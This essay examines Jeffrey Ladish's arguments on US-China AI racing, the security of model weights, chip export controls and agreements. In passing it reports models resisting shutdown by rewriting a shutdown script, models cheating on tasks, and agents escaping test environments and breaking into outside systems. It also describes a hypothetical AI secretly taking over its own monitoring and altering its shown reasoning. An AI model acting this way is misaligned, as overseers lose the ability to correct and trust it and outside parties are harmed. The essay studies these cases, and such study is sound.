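# Jeffrey Ladish on US-China AI competition and the case for international agreements

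## Who is Jeffrey Ladish, and what argument for racing does he oppose?

Jeffrey Ladish is a computer security specialist who directs Palisade Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies dangerous capabilities of AI systems. He opposes the race argument, the claim that the United States must develop AI as fast as it can because China would otherwise develop it first. He wants the two governments to learn enough about each other's AI projects to agree on limits.

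The dispute is about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Training such a model produces a huge set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. Compute is the computing power, mostly advanced chips in data centres, that developers need to train and run models. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same, with little or no human work. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. Ladish fears that recursive self-improvement, if it started soon, would end in loss of control.

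### From Anthropic to Palisade

Ladish came to AI from information security. He had worked as a security engineer and led security at a cryptocurrency company before he started a consultancy, Gordian. Through it he helped build the security programme at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, according to SCAI's *Jeffrey LADISH* (2025), a biographical note from a Singapore conference on AI. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, recalled that in 2022 he and one colleague, both part-time, were the whole security team. He left that year. While he was still there, he and Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI hardware and governance, published *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, an essay on why states would hack AI companies. They expected governments to fear that a rival might be first to artificial general intelligence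 (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. They said this fear alone would be enough to prompt hacking, whether or not it was justified.

He later founded Palisade Research. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (2024), he described its purpose as measuring how well current systems hack, deceive and manipulate, and showing policymakers where the trend leads. For one early project, his group spent a few hundred dollars to strip the safety training out of Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published. He found that many policymakers, unlike researchers, did not know that anyone could do this. When the technology critic Tristan Harris raised the work at a Senate forum, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg answered that people could get the same information from the internet. Ladish agreed, but said the question was where the limits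 should lie for future systems. Around the end of 2024, his team went to Washington to tell congressional and administration staff that AI agents able to hack on their own were coming. Palisade reports that it has since briefed executive branch officials and members of both houses, and that members of Congress have repeatedly cited its research.

He has discussed the race over several years in an essay, a talk and interviews. His 2022 essay with Heim, his February 2024 talk on model weights (he published the text about five months later) and his AXRP interview of 30 April 2024 deal mainly with security and when governments should step in. He says most about China in The Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food*, a podcast interview he gave in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had appeared.

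### The shutdown experiments

Ladish doubts that developers control what they build, and one of Palisade's experiments helps to explain why. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems. A model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would start a script that switched the model off. If the model still managed to answer later problems, for instance by rewriting the script, the researchers counted it as resisting shutdown.

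*Revisiting the shutdown problem*, by the philosopher Thorstad (2026), reports that the three most capable models in the group, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. This is not very surprising, since the models had a task to finish and no instruction to accept being switched off. When the researchers added that instruction, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the prompt said explicitly that shutdown came first even if it interrupted the task. Its resistance dropped to 2% only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

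Researchers at Google DeepMind thought the models had simply received conflicting orders. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they examined the written reasoning of the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro and concluded that it was making a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main goal. When they stated in the prompt that compliance with shutdown took priority, the resistance vanished. Thorstad reports that resistance also disappeared in three leading models in two more of their variations, one where the prompt explained how to shut down (by continuing to ask for the next task) and one where it explained that a more capable system was going to replace them. The last result counts against seeing a fear of death in these experiments, because a model that wanted to survive should have resisted harder when told it would be replaced.

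Ladish doesn't think the models fear death either. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the DeepMind team had compared two explanations, a survival drive and confusion, but left out the one Palisade favoured, a drive to complete tasks. He granted that ambiguity partly explained the behaviour, but Palisade had then tried DeepMind's strongest prompts on its full set of models, and some still resisted. He thinks the models usually understand the instruction and disregard it, though he said he would gladly learn that he was wrong.

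The two camps agree on more than their argument suggests. Both attribute the behaviour to a drive to complete the task. They differ over how much a clear instruction reduces it, and in the figures above, such an instruction eliminates nearly all of it outside Grok 4. Thorstad adds that this was one study of one harmless task, and that the results for the other twelve models might even count as evidence against widespread resistance. It would be hard to base a forecast of catastrophe on this, and Ladish does not try to. He said OpenAI can always pull the plug on a model of this kind.

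Developers now improve models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and the training rewards success. Ladish thinks this produces models that try hard to solve problems but are bad at respecting conditions on how to solve them. He pointed to a report by METR, a group that tests AI models. By his account, METR's evaluators spent most of their effort on keeping models from cheating, and the models cheated more on harder tasks. From this he reasons that models misbehave most where people find the work hardest to check, and few things are harder to check than whether a powerful system will serve humanity well over twenty or fifty years. This is an extrapolation, and he doesn't claim that present models are plotting anything. He would count it as progress if models stopped cheating on tasks nobody can easily verify.

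### The case for racing

If developers have imperfect control over their systems, slowing down seems like the obvious response. The usual reason for not doing so is the race argument. In *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, a 2026 podcast episode from the Council on Foreign Relations, Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, said he had just watched the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic make this argument in an interview, saying that they would like to slow down but China would not.

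1. AI will decide military and economic power. If AI systems start to improve themselves, a short lead could quickly grow into one that no rival can close.
2. China will not stop. It has said since 2017 that it means to lead the world in AI by 2030, and an American pause would give its developers time to catch up.
3. A Chinese lead would be dangerous, because an authoritarian government could then dominate the democracies economically and militarily.
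4. So the United States must stay ahead, even at some cost in safety.

The second premise does not require China to be sprinting today. It is enough that Chinese developers would carry on while American ones waited.

The argument took hold in Washington after China published that 2017 plan, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. The same year, OpenAI's Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2021, a national commission under Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. In October 2022, the Biden administration imposed broad export controls on the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment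 to China. ChatGPT came out the next month, and officials increasingly adopted the idea that AGI was close and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance.

The Trump administration kept the goal of winning the race but changed what winning meant. For David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, victory meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", which is a reason to sell chips abroad. Anthropic has cited the race to argue for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, has cited it to argue against them. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before release, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Transformer acknowledges that some of these advocates have legitimate concerns, and a commercial motive does not make an argument false. Still, people use the same premises to argue both for selling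 chips to China and for withholding them, so the fourth step leaves open what staying ahead means.

Other critics dispute the second premise, denying that Beijing is in this race at all. Transformer points out that China's main blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative, is about spreading the technology through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In its five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. It has also not pooled the country's compute, which a serious state drive for AGI would require. Graylin told the Council on Foreign Relations that China spends $50 billion to $80 billion a year on AI, compared with more than $1 trillion in the United States. He called the belief that China would race on while America slowed "complete BS", since Chinese regulators have already checked more than 700 models before release.

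All this is good evidence of what the Chinese state wants now, but weaker evidence of what it would do if it came to believe that AGI was near. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* made the case for racing to a wide audience, predicted that the Communist Party would come to believe this. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, already say they want to build AGI. Graylin himself puts Chinese models within two or three percent of American ones on benchmarks, so China would not start far behind if Beijing changed its mind late.

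### Where Ladish disagrees

Ladish accepts more of the race argument than these critics do. Since at least 2022, he has expected states to treat AI as a strategic prize. He also takes seriously the possibility of a sudden jump in AI ability, while Graylin thinks American policy relies far too much on that idea. His case therefore does not depend on China being harmless or uninterested. He disputes three assumptions needed to conclude that the danger of a Chinese lead justifies racing: that the United States can keep a lead, that a lead would bring safety, and that the rivals cannot reach an agreement.

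His security work bears on the first assumption. In the February 2024 talk, he judged that AI companies could not protect their model weights from a top state attacker that made stealing them a priority. He was talking more about misuse and accidents than national advantage, but his judgment also matters for the race, because a rival that copies the weights gains much of the lead.

Ladish told AXRP in 2024 that a developer would have "gone too far" if its AI systems could build a successor more than twice as good without human help. Two years later he called it "pretty insane" to hand AI development over to AI systems now, because nobody understands their motives well enough. That objection applies equally to American and Chinese laboratories. He also told The Cognitive Revolution that a wide gap between the two countries' models could make both governments paranoid, each wondering whether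 the other's agents were already inside its computers.

The record so far supports pessimism about whether rivals can agree. The historian Ferguson (2026) saw "little sign" in June of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China. There had been some movement towards talks, though. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*, written after a group visited Shanghai and Beijing in April to discuss loss of control, noted that AI would be on the agenda of that spring's summit. Ladish concedes that each developer fears the others will go ahead if it holds back. He treats this as a coordination problem that governments can solve, beginning with each country knowing where the other's chips are. He thinks the monitoring is technically quite feasible and that the biggest difficulty is "the politics and the messaging".

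## Can a country win an AI race if its models can be stolen?

A lead in AI is worth little if a rival can copy it. In his February 2024 talk, Ladish argued that market pressure would not make AI companies protect their model weights from the best state attackers. He also called the problem "quite solvable". If he is right, a country could in principle protect its lead.

### What states have stolen before

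Ladish's examples were thefts from organisations with strong reasons to guard their secrets. He put US spending on the intellectual property of the F-35 fighter at more than $50 billion, yet China took many of the plans and used them to build a similar aircraft. The hackers first broke into some of the less secure companies on the project, then used that access to reach others. AI companies also depend on software and hardware from many suppliers, so poor security at one supplier can expose a company even if its own security is good.

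Chinese state hackers also took 22 million personnel records from the US government. Applicants for security clearances have to describe their debts, romantic relationships and foreign contacts, all useful for blackmail. The CIA kept its records in a different database, but the theft could still expose CIA staff posing as diplomats. A diplomat who should have had a clearance but did not appear in the stolen files probably worked for the CIA. The United States had to pull these staff out of posts around the world.

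Hackers can carry out some thefts without a state's backing. In 2022, a group called Lapsus$ tricked its way into Nvidia and Microsoft and stole source code from both. Ladish said it was only a slight exaggeration to call them a group of teenagers.

Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how often states succeed. Leaked records from America's National Security Agency (NSA) list many targets that never disclosed a break-in. Ladish told AXRP that this had frustrated him at Anthropic, because a security team that sees no intruder can't tell whether its defences worked or the intruder hid well, whereas an engineer who keeps servers running can check how often they fail. For the same reason, it is hard to check claims that states have already broken into AI labs. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the founders of the security firm Gladstone AI, says China has "almost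 certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab. Ladish said in 2024 that he expected states had already stolen weights or other crucial secrets, but he named no case. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* cites a smaller but documented theft, by a Chinese national who was arrested after taking AI code from Google.

### How secure are the labs?

Ladish measured the companies against the five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from RAND, an American research institute. The report defines each level by the attackers it should stop.

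| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Opportunists who send out mass phishing emails or ransomware |
| SL3 | Organised criminals and disloyal insiders |
| SL4 | Most state attackers, and the best ones if the target is not a priority |
| SL5 | The best state attackers, even if the target is a top priority |

In 2024, his "informed guess" was that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. He gave the same estimate about a year later in The Cognitive Revolution's *Reward Hacking by Reasoning Models & Loss of Control Scenarios*, and added that even most of the military had not reached SL5. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger protections for its weights, but described them as measures against non-state attackers. By mid-2026, according to the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, frontier companies were at roughly SL3, with a few SL4 measures. All these figures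 are estimates because the labs' levels are not public, as Lisa Thiergart noted in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres.

If the estimates are about right, the labs gained perhaps half a level in two years and still had two to go. They were also still making elementary mistakes. In March 2026, a misconfigured system at Anthropic left nearly 3,000 unpublished files open to anyone with the right link, as Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* describes. Later that month, the company accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach the Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. No one reported a theft of weights in any of these cases, but a company that makes such mistakes would probably struggle against a foreign intelligence service.

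Attackers are also improving. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time from discovering a software flaw to confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. RAND defines its security levels by the attackers they stop, so a lab has to keep improving to stay at the same level.

RAND thought that SL5 might take five years of work, which would end in 2029 if counted from 2024. Ladish hoped it could go faster but said he didn't know enough to judge. According to SecurityWeek, the requirements include isolated networks for training and research, and chips that can run a model without the unencrypted weights ever leaving secure hardware. The field was still writing down the requirements in May 2026, when a first detailed standard for SL5 data centres, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared.

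### Why a stolen model is worth more than stolen plans

The files China took weren't enough to build an F-35, which also requires factories and know-how that engineers carry in their heads. A trained model is nearly a finished product, and a thief with suitable chips can start using it almost at once. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who worked on both RAND reports, said running a large language model usually costs less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words. The thief might still have to work out details of the model's design, but Nevo thought this was minor compared with training a model. The developer could no longer monitor how people used the stolen model, and the model's safety training wouldn't help much either, as Palisade's work on Llama 2 had shown.

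Ladish told AXRP that someone with the weights of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could quickly launch a strong competitor, but would also need the source code and the engineers to train its successor. By this reasoning, a country that stole weights once would catch up and then start to fall behind again. It would have to keep stealing, unless the stolen model could do AI research by itself. Aschenbrenner worries most about that exception. If China stole a model that was about to automate AI research, it could begin its own recursive self-improvement, and he thinks any American lead would vanish.

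Ladish thinks source code may matter even more than weights, because he expects the greatest danger to come from someone building a more powerful system. A careful developer might stop at a very capable model and spend a long time making it safe, but anyone who had stolen the code could train the next one without waiting.

Code is also harder to guard than model weights, partly because more employees need to work with it and partly because it is so small. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If a data centre's outgoing connection were limited to 10 gigabytes a day, copying the weights out would take 200 days, while copying out ten megabytes of source code would take about a minute and a half. A company with many customers would have to allow more traffic, but the code would still get out 200,000 times faster than the weights.

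AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, replied that code is useless without the compute to train a model, while weights already contain the results of that computation. Chinese developers have trouble buying enough advanced chips, so they might gain more from stolen weights than from stolen code.

The ideas behind the code can be stolen too. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways to steal the methods that make AI systems better. Some of these methods can be explained in a short conversation. The paper's main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. To keep it from the most capable states, companies might have to work in isolated buildings and restrict remote work and travel. Researchers who can easily find another job may not accept these restrictions.

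### How a race could undo itself

Ladish guessed that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's budget, though he warned that this was not a careful estimate. If American company A had 100 units to spend and put a third into security, it would have 67 left for research. If its American rival, company B, had the same budget but spent only 5 on security, it would have 95 left, over 40% more than A. If spending decides who wins, B would build the better model. If a foreign intelligence service then stole that model, A's security spending would have protected only the weaker one. If both companies spent a third on security, neither would lose ground to the other and both models would be much safer.

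Ladish called this a "tragedy of the commons". He thought commercial incentives might take companies to SL3, and some to SL4, but not to SL5. He compared them with start-ups, which often neglect security, sensibly, because they are more likely to fail from a lack of customers than from a hack. OpenAI could lose its weights and still be very successful. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, only SL5 would give real assurance, but a safety-minded company should not introduce it unilaterally, partly because less careful companies would pressure it to rush.

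Applied to the race with China, the argument goes like this:

1. Companies that compete hard underspend on security, because their rivals would overtake them otherwise.
2. A top state attacker can therefore steal their weights and code.
3. The theft hands the attacker much of the lead.
4. The attacker is likely to be less careful with the model than its developer was.
5. So a race meant to keep powerful AI away from a dangerous rival may end up delivering it to that rival.

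Ladish stated the first, second and fourth steps himself. He came close to stating the third when he said that a thief in China or Russia would gain a great deal from GPT-4's weights. The fifth is an inference. In 2024, he used these points to argue for better security and did not present them as a reply to the race argument.

The fourth step seems the weakest. Ladish argued that developers' safety plans require patience, and that a government that steals a model because it feels under pressure is unlikely to have much. He added that a thief is behind by definition, so it has a reason to remove any safeguard that makes the model slower or less useful. This is plausible for a country in a panic, but intelligence services routinely steal valuable technology, and China's theft of aircraft plans doesn't show that it tests its aircraft badly. The argument doesn't need the thief to be reckless,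 however. Once a second country has the model, the first can't slow down without worrying about the second, and that alone makes caution harder.

### What Ladish wants governments to do

If companies won't reach SL5 by themselves, someone has to force them or help them. Ladish told AXRP that a government that shared his beliefs would have frontier developers work in very secure environments, report closely on what they were doing and operate "more like a nuclear weapons project" than a technology company. He thought even a 10% chance that AGI was two years away would justify drastic measures. He was concerned about loss of control as well as theft. An essay in War on the Rocks also compares AI companies to private nuclear facilities, and calls it "a recipe for failure" to leave companies to defend themselves against a determined state.

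Ladish proposed a partnership in which government and companies each do what they are better at, rather than a full government takeover of the job. Governments have the best attackers, and a company needs attackers that good to test whether it has reached SL5. Ordinary security testers can't plant a spy among the staff or tamper with a supplier's software. Governments can also screen employees more thoroughly than hiring laws allow companies to, and put armed guards around data centres. But hackers have broken into the NSA and the FBI too, and most of the best defenders work for technology companies, which pay far better and also understand the AI systems.

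Ladish left open what form this should take, mentioning full or partial nationalisation as possibilities. He favoured some centralisation, since every additional project gives attackers another target. But having fewer projects also gives more power to whoever controls them. Ladish said he was "quite worried" about a government monopoly on one of the most powerful technologies ever and wanted ways to hold the government accountable, though he didn't describe any. He still made the proposal because he knew of no other way to reach SL5.

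### Could the United States lock down its labs and win?

Aschenbrenner sees the same weakness but reaches a different conclusion. He thinks American labs are handing their secrets to the Chinese Communist Party, and he wants the government to help secure the labs so that the United States can stay ahead. His proposed measures include data centres with military-grade protection and no outside connection, research offices built for classified work, and constant monitoring of staff. He cites an unnamed security expert who thought only something close to a government project could reduce the chance of theft to below 10%.

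He also sees the commons problem, but thinks it has an easy answer at the national level. A security programme that slowed research by 10% could hurt one company, but the country is better off with secret research at 90% speed than with full-speed research that China immediately steals.

A rough calculation supports him. Suppose the United States is twelve months ahead and China, without stealing anything, advances as fast as American labs do today. If security slows the Americans by 10%, they lose 1.2 months of their lead each year and stay ahead for ten years. If it slows them by a third, they stay ahead for three years. That may be too pessimistic, since spending a third of the budget on security need not slow research by a third. With no security and constant theft, the United States has no lead at all. The slowdown from SL5 therefore doesn't make it a bad choice for the country, but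 a larger slowdown shortens the time the country stays ahead.

The history of the atomic bomb is less encouraging. Aschenbrenner praises American physicists for adopting secrecy in time to keep their work from the Nazis, but Soviet spies still got through. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, they passed on the design of the plutonium bomb and most likely sped up the Soviet programme. The spies got in partly because the Manhattan Project needed talent too badly to be selective in hiring. AI companies have the same problem, and many of their best researchers are foreign citizens.

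Because of this, the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, rejected security clearances for everyone and suggested a narrower goal. He would protect the weights of the most important models and accept that many research secrets will leak. Few employees need direct access to the weights, and a company could require several people to approve any transfer out of the data centre. Governments could pay for some of the research so that no company bears the whole cost. This looks much more achievable than Aschenbrenner's programme, but it gives up on protecting most of the know-how. That know-how would help a rival build the next model, and Aschenbrenner considers protecting it even more urgent than protecting the weights.

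### Copying a model without stealing it

Even if a developer's weights and code were perfectly protected, a competitor could still copy its model through distillation. The competitor sends a large number of questions to the stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. This requires only access to the product, and Brundage notes that it is hard to prevent without making the product less useful.

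In September 2026, US authorities accused Chinese AI companies of distilling American models. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. People disagree about how much of China's progress it explains.

Brundage argued in 2025 that people sometimes overstated the effect of distillation. He had not seen anyone prove that DeepSeek partly distilled its R1 model from OpenAI's o1, and even if it had, R1 still did worse than OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks.

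Distillation also works only on models that the copier can use. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that the most capable models are probably ones that companies run internally. A lab that kept its best model to itself and guarded it well could therefore stay ahead of rivals who distilled everything it sold. That lead would matter most if the model could improve itself, the case Aschenbrenner has in mind. Better protection of weights would do little to stop rivals from distilling the products on sale today.

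### Security buys time

Ladish disagrees with Aschenbrenner mainly about what a protected lead is for. In the early 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he said security was useful and "buys us some time", but could not contain systems much better at hacking than the people guarding them. He compared those guards to six-year-olds trying to keep out professional hackers.

Ladish added that China is not the only threat, because a model trying to leave the lab might find a Chinese spy on the staff and make a deal. Aschenbrenner also worries about uncontrolled AI, and he wants a lead of a year or two partly so that American developers have time to make their systems safe. But developers could keep the weights secure and still not use the time that way.

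## Would an American lead, backed by chip export controls, keep anyone safe?

In his May 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Ladish gave two reasons to doubt that anyone would be safe even if American labs secured their models and stayed ahead of China. The leading developer could lose control of its own AI, and a large lead could make each government fear that the other had secretly taken over its computers.

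### Being first does not mean being in control

Ladish objects to letting AI systems take over AI research because nobody understands their motives well enough. If he is right, an American company that did this first would be taking the same risk as a Chinese one. He did not mention nationality, so applying his objection to the race is a small inference.

He also described how a developer might lose control of an AI system without noticing. A system that sought more power would seek more compute, most of which is in the labs, where people monitor the models. It would therefore have a reason to take over the monitoring. Researchers would keep reading its written reasoning without knowing that the system had altered it, and because nothing would look wrong, the company would still think it was winning the race.

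American labs have already had smaller failures. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research group Forethought, lists several from the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They also used a German software wiki as their own message board and got into a non-public statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. These incidents count against the idea that an American developer is a safe one, though they don't prove that a more capable system would escape permanently.

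Ladish's argument holds only for a limited time. He said it was "totally plausible" that people would be ready to automate AI research in five or ten years. If a lead gave American developers that long to learn how to control their systems, and they used the time for that, his argument would be much weaker.

### How a large lead could frighten both sides

The second argument applies even if people keep control of AI. Ladish thinks agents may for a while be superhuman at many hacking tasks but still poor at long-term planning. During that period, people could probably use their own agents to protect important computers, even against other states, but only if the two sides' agents were reasonably well matched. If American models were far better, he said, the United States could potentially control Chinese infrastructure without the Chinese or their agents detecting it. He said China could do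 the same to the United States if its models were far ahead.

A government that feared this would struggle to reassure itself. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50% chance that American agents are inside its power grid, then searches the grid and finds nothing. If its defenders would catch nine out of ten intruders, the probability falls to about 9%. If the agents are so good that the defenders would catch only one in ten, it falls only to about 47%. A clean search therefore provides less reassurance as the gap between the two countries' models widens. Beijing also couldn't easily check an American promise to stay out.

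Ladish said this would make both countries "very paranoid", but he did not predict what they would do about it. One danger is that the weaker country acts before it falls further behind, as a 2025 FP Analytics report cited in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) warned. If Beijing believed that American companies were nearing AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the AI projects themselves. Bauschard wrote that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window".

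Anthropic, by contrast, sees the danger in a close race. In a May 2026 policy paper, the company said it hoped democracies would secure a commanding lead by 2028 and so avoid "a destabilizing neck-and-neck race". A close race gives both sides a reason to cut corners, and a country that is far ahead has more room to be careful. But this argument is about how the leader would behave, while the fear of hidden hackers mostly affects the follower. Both could be right, in which case a wider gap would reduce the pressure to cut corners but increase the follower's fear.

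An essay in Lawfare argues for parity because, if both countries obtained transformative AI at the same time, the present balance of power would survive and war would become less likely. It also notes that experts disagree about whether a trailing country could disable the leader's AI by force without starting a full-scale war. If it couldn't, it might well decide to live with its fear. States have put up with undetected hacking for decades without going to war over it. An intruder who can switch off a power grid is more alarming than one who copies personnel files, but nobody knows how much more a government would risk to remove the first kind.

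### The case for staying ahead

The best reply to Ladish comes from Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, who shares much of his worry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down and gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, in the Hugging Face break-in, a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two to work on alignment, meaning getting AI systems to act as people intend, could greatly reduce the risk.

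However, he thought democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead. In the passage on China, which Bauschard quotes in full, Amodei gave two reasons why a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies were "carefully preventing". Even if the projects avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

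The first reason is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Chinese labs might still be more careless, but the American record is not good enough to assume so. The second reason is stronger, and Ladish's point about motives does not rebut it. AI that people can control could be a formidable weapon, and it would then matter a great deal which government had it.

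Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he objects to treating a lead as one thing. The United States might have the best model while China had AI at work in more factories, and drones require minerals, engineers and supply lines as well as good software. He would rather ask what a particular advantage lets one side do, whether the other can counter it, and how long it will last. He also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI could escape human control and then assuming, when discussing China, that it will obey the state that owns it. The charge is a little unfair, because Amodei's passage on China covers both possibilities.

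Two days after the essay appeared, People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted an expert who called such rhetoric "groundless". Chinese state media would probably say that about most American restrictions, but the response suggests it would be hard to persuade Beijing that the United States wants a bigger lead for the sake of caution.

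The lead may also be too short for the slowdown its supporters want. Parrack puts the American lead in AI research at a few months. By Amodei's rule, that would allow a slowdown of a few months, but he wants a year or two, and Ladish spoke of five or ten. To get more time, the United States would need either a much bigger lead or China's agreement to slow down as well. Amodei wants to try for both. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed setting legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

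In 2024, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asked in *'Winning' AI Arms Races* what the United States planned to do after winning. If it reached AGI a year or two before China and then let China catch up, it would have gained little. To avoid that, it would have to use its lead to stop China or make a deal.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, supports preparing for a deal. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to make it possible to slow automated AI research. IFP examined their case in a report the following month and found that AI companies were making rapid progress towards automating their research, but that the effect on the speed of AI progress was much less clear. Anthropic's own tests suggested that its latest models were improving faster than the earlier trend, while Epoch AI,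 a research group, had found no recent acceleration in its independent tests.

IFP thought the risk serious enough to prepare for anyway, and made 23 recommendations. Seven would extend the American lead to give the country more "time and leverage". They include tighter chip controls, action against distillation, better protection for model weights and more electricity for data centres. The same plan also calls for the United States to use its existing AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to check compliance.

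The plan depends on how the United States would use its leverage. China would have a reason to accept limits if it got more chips in return, or if refusing meant getting fewer. If the United States kept the controls in place whatever China did, as Amodei seems to want, they would keep the United States ahead but give China no extra reason to sign. China might still agree, but out of fear of losing control of its own AI rather than because of the chips.

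Ladish argues against automating AI research yet and against expecting a wide gap between the two countries to bring safety, but these arguments do not refute IFP's plan. They also do not settle whether a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one, and he does not propose that the United States stop alone. He disagrees with anyone who would use a lead to get through recursive self-improvement first. Amodei's November proposals bring him quite close to Ladish on that point.

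### What chip controls can do

Export controls target compute, where the American advantage is much larger than in research. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports an estimate, cited by Anthropic, that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would reach only 4% of Nvidia's total compute in 2026. That figure covers only two manufacturers, and Chinese companies also use foreign chips, so it can't be compared directly with the nine-to-one ratio.

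A shortage of chips limits what a thief can do with a stolen model. If China copied the best American model and both countries devoted the same share of their compute to running it, the United States could still run nine copies for every Chinese one. It would probably also improve the model faster. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. Research speed therefore grows roughly with the square root of compute. If the same were true of whole countries, nine times the compute would make American research about three times as fast, even just after a theft. This partly answers Aschenbrenner's fear that a stolen model able to do AI research would wipe out the American lead.

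Parrack concludes that the United States has room to slow down. The American lab in the example could match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers. The United States would also have more compute left for running AI across the economy or the armed forces. If China had one unit of compute and used half of it for research, the United States could match that with half a unit of its nine. It would then have 8.5 units left to China's 0.5, or 17 times as much.

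If this is right, the United States could slow down for much longer than its research lead of a few months suggests. But Parrack calls that lead "functionally illusory" if China can copy most of it overnight, so the labs would have to use the slowdown to improve their security. The advantage would also shrink if China pooled its compute in one project while American companies kept theirs separate.

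Anthropic has made chips the centre of its case to Congress. At a Senate hearing in December 2025, the company's witness, Chhabra (2025), called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could help China close the gap. Keeping chips from Chinese rivals also helps Anthropic's business, but the figures above give the claim some support.

The United States still restricts sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. The Trump administration has loosened one part of the wider system of controls and tightened another. In May 2025, it withdrew the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. It acted two days before the rule was due to take effect, arguing that the rule would have "stifled American innovation", according to NIPP (2026), an American defence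 policy institute.

By April 2026, the Commerce Department had written to some American manufacturers to stop them from supplying certain plants of Hua Hong, a Chinese chipmaker, but the company as a whole was not under trade sanctions. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, Hua Hong was reportedly about to take over some production of Huawei's AI chips. In August, IFP was still asking Congress and the Commerce Department to close gaps in the chip controls and strengthen the controls on equipment from the United States and its allies.

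Jason Matheny of RAND has argued that chip controls, which are supposed to make theft harmless, may lead to more of it. A developer that can't buy enough chips to train its own models has more to gain from stealing or distilling somebody else's, so controls make good security at American labs more urgent. They also give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Chinese chipmakers, although China already wanted to make its own chips. In 2014, Beijing adopted a plan to lead the world in every part of the chip industry by 2030.

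Ladish seems not to have taken a public position on export controls, so the implications here are inferred from his other views. He told The Cognitive Revolution that a model's power depends heavily on how much compute it has, which is a reason to care who gets the chips. But controls that widened the American lead would also add to the mutual fear he described. And if they led China to rely on its own chips, the United States would find it harder to know how many there were and where they had gone, and Ladish considers that information essential to any deal.

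## What agreement does Ladish want with China, and could it be verified?

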